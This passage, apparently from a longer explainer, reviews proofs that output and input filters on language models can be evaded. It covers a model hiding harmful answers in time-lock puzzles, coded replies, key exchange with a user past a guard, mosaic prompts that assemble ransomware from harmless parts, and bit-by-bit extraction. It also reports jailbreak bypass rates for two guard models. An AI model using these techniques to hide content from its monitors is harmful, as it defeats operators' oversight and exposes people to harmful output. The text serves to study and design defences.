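They prove that a modified model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers to a harmless prompt, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The modified model can quickly hide an answer in a puzzle that takes very long to solve. A recipient might spend a day solving it, but a filter can't hold back every answer for a day.

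The formal theorem uses a puzzle so hard that neither the filter nor any real recipient could solve it. According to the paper, an easier puzzle would also work, but against a narrower range of filters.

Neither theorem prevents an output guard from catching a harmful answer that the target writes in plain English.

### An answer that could mean anything

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reached a broader conclusion about outputs that holds regardless of the filter's speed. They assumed that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it, and that the model can follow any instruction to transform its answer. Under these assumptions, they proved that a filter that sees only the answer must allow everything or forbid everything.

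Suppose the filter allows "The library opens at nine" and blocks some harmful sentence. The user may have told the model to use a code in which the library sentence stands for the harmful one. The library sentence looks the same either way, so the filter must block it to guarantee that the harmful message never gets through. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed sentence, so the filter would have to block them all.

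This standard is demanding, since a useful filter can tolerate some doubt, and almost everyone who receives the library sentence wants to know when the library opens. To set up that code, the user would also need to know the harmful sentence already, and would then have no reason to ask for it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Position*, a revised version of the paper, that attackers would usually need a code that works on answers they haven't seen. Common ciphers do this, but their output tends to look like gibberish, which a filter can refuse. Ball and colleagues' method is more worrying in this respect because the coded text looks ordinary.

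Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to a guard that also reads the prompt, as Anthropic's does. But in principle, a user and a model could use the kind of key exchange that protects web traffic to agree on a secret key, even while the guard reads every message. The guard would detect an exchange of unusual numbers followed by an unreadable answer, so it could block the answer but not decode it.

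For prompts, the team relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that no single method can examine every possible computer program and correctly decide whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can correctly judge every prompt by what its program would do. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealized machines with unlimited memory, as the paper acknowledges. Virus scanners have the same limitation and are still useful, so filters can be worth using even though they should be expected to make mistakes.

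### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

Some attacks use no encoding, so decoding does not expose them. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless parts, requests each part in a separate conversation and assembles the results. Their main example is ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can be a normal programming task, so a guard may be correct to allow each request.

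The user must know how the parts fit together. At the extreme, anyone can get every letter of the alphabet from a model, but the letters are useless to them unless they already know what to write. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to assemble, and the team recommends judging the danger case by case.

They also consider a system that can give only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". In theory, a user could ask for a forbidden answer one bit at a time, in separate conversations. An answer of 607 tokens, the average in the Claude.ai sample, has roughly 2,400 characters, or 19,000 bits, and would take one conversation per bit. With a form that allows 20,160 different replies, such as the library's form without its message field, about 1,400 conversations would be enough. The model would also have to produce the same hidden answer every time.

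Judging by these numbers, restricting replies seems useful but isn't a complete defence. An operator would probably notice 19,000 similar conversations from one account, but a mosaic of three or four programming requests is much harder to notice, especially if the user spreads them over several accounts or several companies' models.

### Security rules instead of judging meaning

Glukhov and colleagues propose treating the problem as one of computer security. An operator would limit what a message can do, and so rely less on correctly judging what it means.

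Part of their proposal is to replace free text with approved templates, a stricter version of the format lists discussed earlier. An e-mail assistant might accept requests such as "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]". A classifier picks the closest template, and the system stores the details separately, so some later steps can work without them. The operator can check a short list of templates in advance. An encoded harmful answer would pass only if it matched an approved template, which is extremely unlikely. If both requests and answers came from fixed lists, the operator could replace the model with a lookup table, but the assistant would be much less useful.

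They also propose access controls, which give each user, model, tool and file a level of trust. A tool carries out instructions only from a source at its own level or higher. A model can't read files below the level it is working at or change files above it.

Suppose an assistant that can send payments is asked to handle an e-mail from a stranger. The e-mail is low-trust, so the assistant can't read it directly. A separate low-trust model reads it and chooses an approved summary, such as "[Sender] reminds about payment for Invoice [Number]". Instructions hidden in the e-mail's wording don't reach the assistant, whether or not a decoder could have found them.

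These controls work best when an attacker wants the system to take an action. They do little against a user who wants harmful information for their own use, because such a user needs only the text. In a general chat service, where people expect to ask about anything, approved templates would rule out most of what people use the service for.

### What follows for decoders and normalizers

A guard with an added decoder, translator or perplexity check is still one filter, so the theorem on input filters applies if the combined running time is short enough. These additions can help with Base64 or Welsh, which take little work to decode. But if decoding a message requires ten seconds of computation, no added step can do it in a tenth of a second.

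Refusing opaque strings works against a puzzle pasted in as a long number, but not against one hidden in word choices, because text with a hidden puzzle has the same perplexity and characters per token as any other text from the innocent source. Unicode cleaning would also leave such text unchanged if it was already in standard form.

Paraphrasing the prompt could do more, provided that the target model receives only the paraphrase, because rewording changes the choices that carry the message. Ball and colleagues proved that filters that rewrite prompts can also fail if the hidden signal survives every kind of edit the filter makes. Their proof assumes that the user and the model share a secret key, and that someone can build a watermark (a hidden mark in text) that survives those edits. They note that nobody can yet build a watermark that survives all edits. Thorough paraphrasing might therefore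 remove many hidden messages, but it would also remove details that honest users need.

### Giving the guard as much compute as the target

A guard with as much computing time as the target could solve any puzzle the target could, and the basic theorem would no longer apply. Giving the guard that much time could nearly double the cost of running the system, and would add a long delay if the target had to wait for the verdict.

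Ball and colleagues also ask who would make such a powerful guard safe. If its makers could make it reliably refuse harmful requests, they could use it to answer users and drop the model it was guarding.

A guard with as much compute as the target can still give the wrong verdict. It might have time to solve a puzzle but fail to detect that the prompt contains one, or it might decode the request but misclassify it as safe. In *Blind, Not Weak*, an adaptive attacker still usually succeeded when the target itself did the decoding. The theorems for shared keys and output filters also apply to a guard as powerful as the target.

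An alternative that takes less compute is to let the target model decode the input and examine its internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. The theorems don't cover this method because they assume a filter with no access to the model's internals. If the target decodes a hidden request, the decoded content should appear somewhere in its activity, where a probe might detect it. Glukhov and colleagues leave such methods aside because a probe can make mistakes and attackers can try to fool it, so it offers no guarantee. A probe may still be worthwhile for an operator who wants fewer harmful answers.

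### Would a real model behave this way?

Ball and colleagues prove that models exist for which filtering fails, but not that any deployed model is one of them. Their modified model searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys whatever it finds, which no company would deliberately train a model to do. An ordinary model needs instructions for decoding a message, and a guard can read those instructions, which makes the attack much easier to notice.

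Ball and colleagues call the modified model "contrived" but argue that the result still matters. An outside body that checks models without access to their internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one exception rules out a general guarantee. They also cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took over $60 million through a flaw that had seemed unrealistic. But one case doesn't show how often unrealistic flaws become real ones. Their argument about outside checks is stronger, and it leads them to recommend in the revised paper that auditors have access to a model's weights.

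The theorem also measures time in computing steps, which fits current chat models poorly. An ordinary program can square large numbers far faster than a language model can by writing out the arithmetic. If the target had no tools, a filter with a calculator might solve the puzzle first. The imbalance the theorem assumes is more realistic when the target can run code for minutes or hours while the filter has only a fraction of a second.

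Most disguises in published tests are much simpler than a time-lock puzzle. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an October 2025 study in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues found a gap between filters and models in production systems. Fairoze said the study used no actual cryptography.

Ball and colleagues also tested only simple encodings, running two small guards on 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plaintext and in five common codes. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plaintext prompts and 66% to 88% of the encoded ones. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 79% and 78% to 92%. But each encoded conversation the guards received also contained the decoded prompt in plain English, so they didn't need to decode anything. The higher rates therefore can't be evidence of a computational limit and look more like the policy failures described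 earlier.
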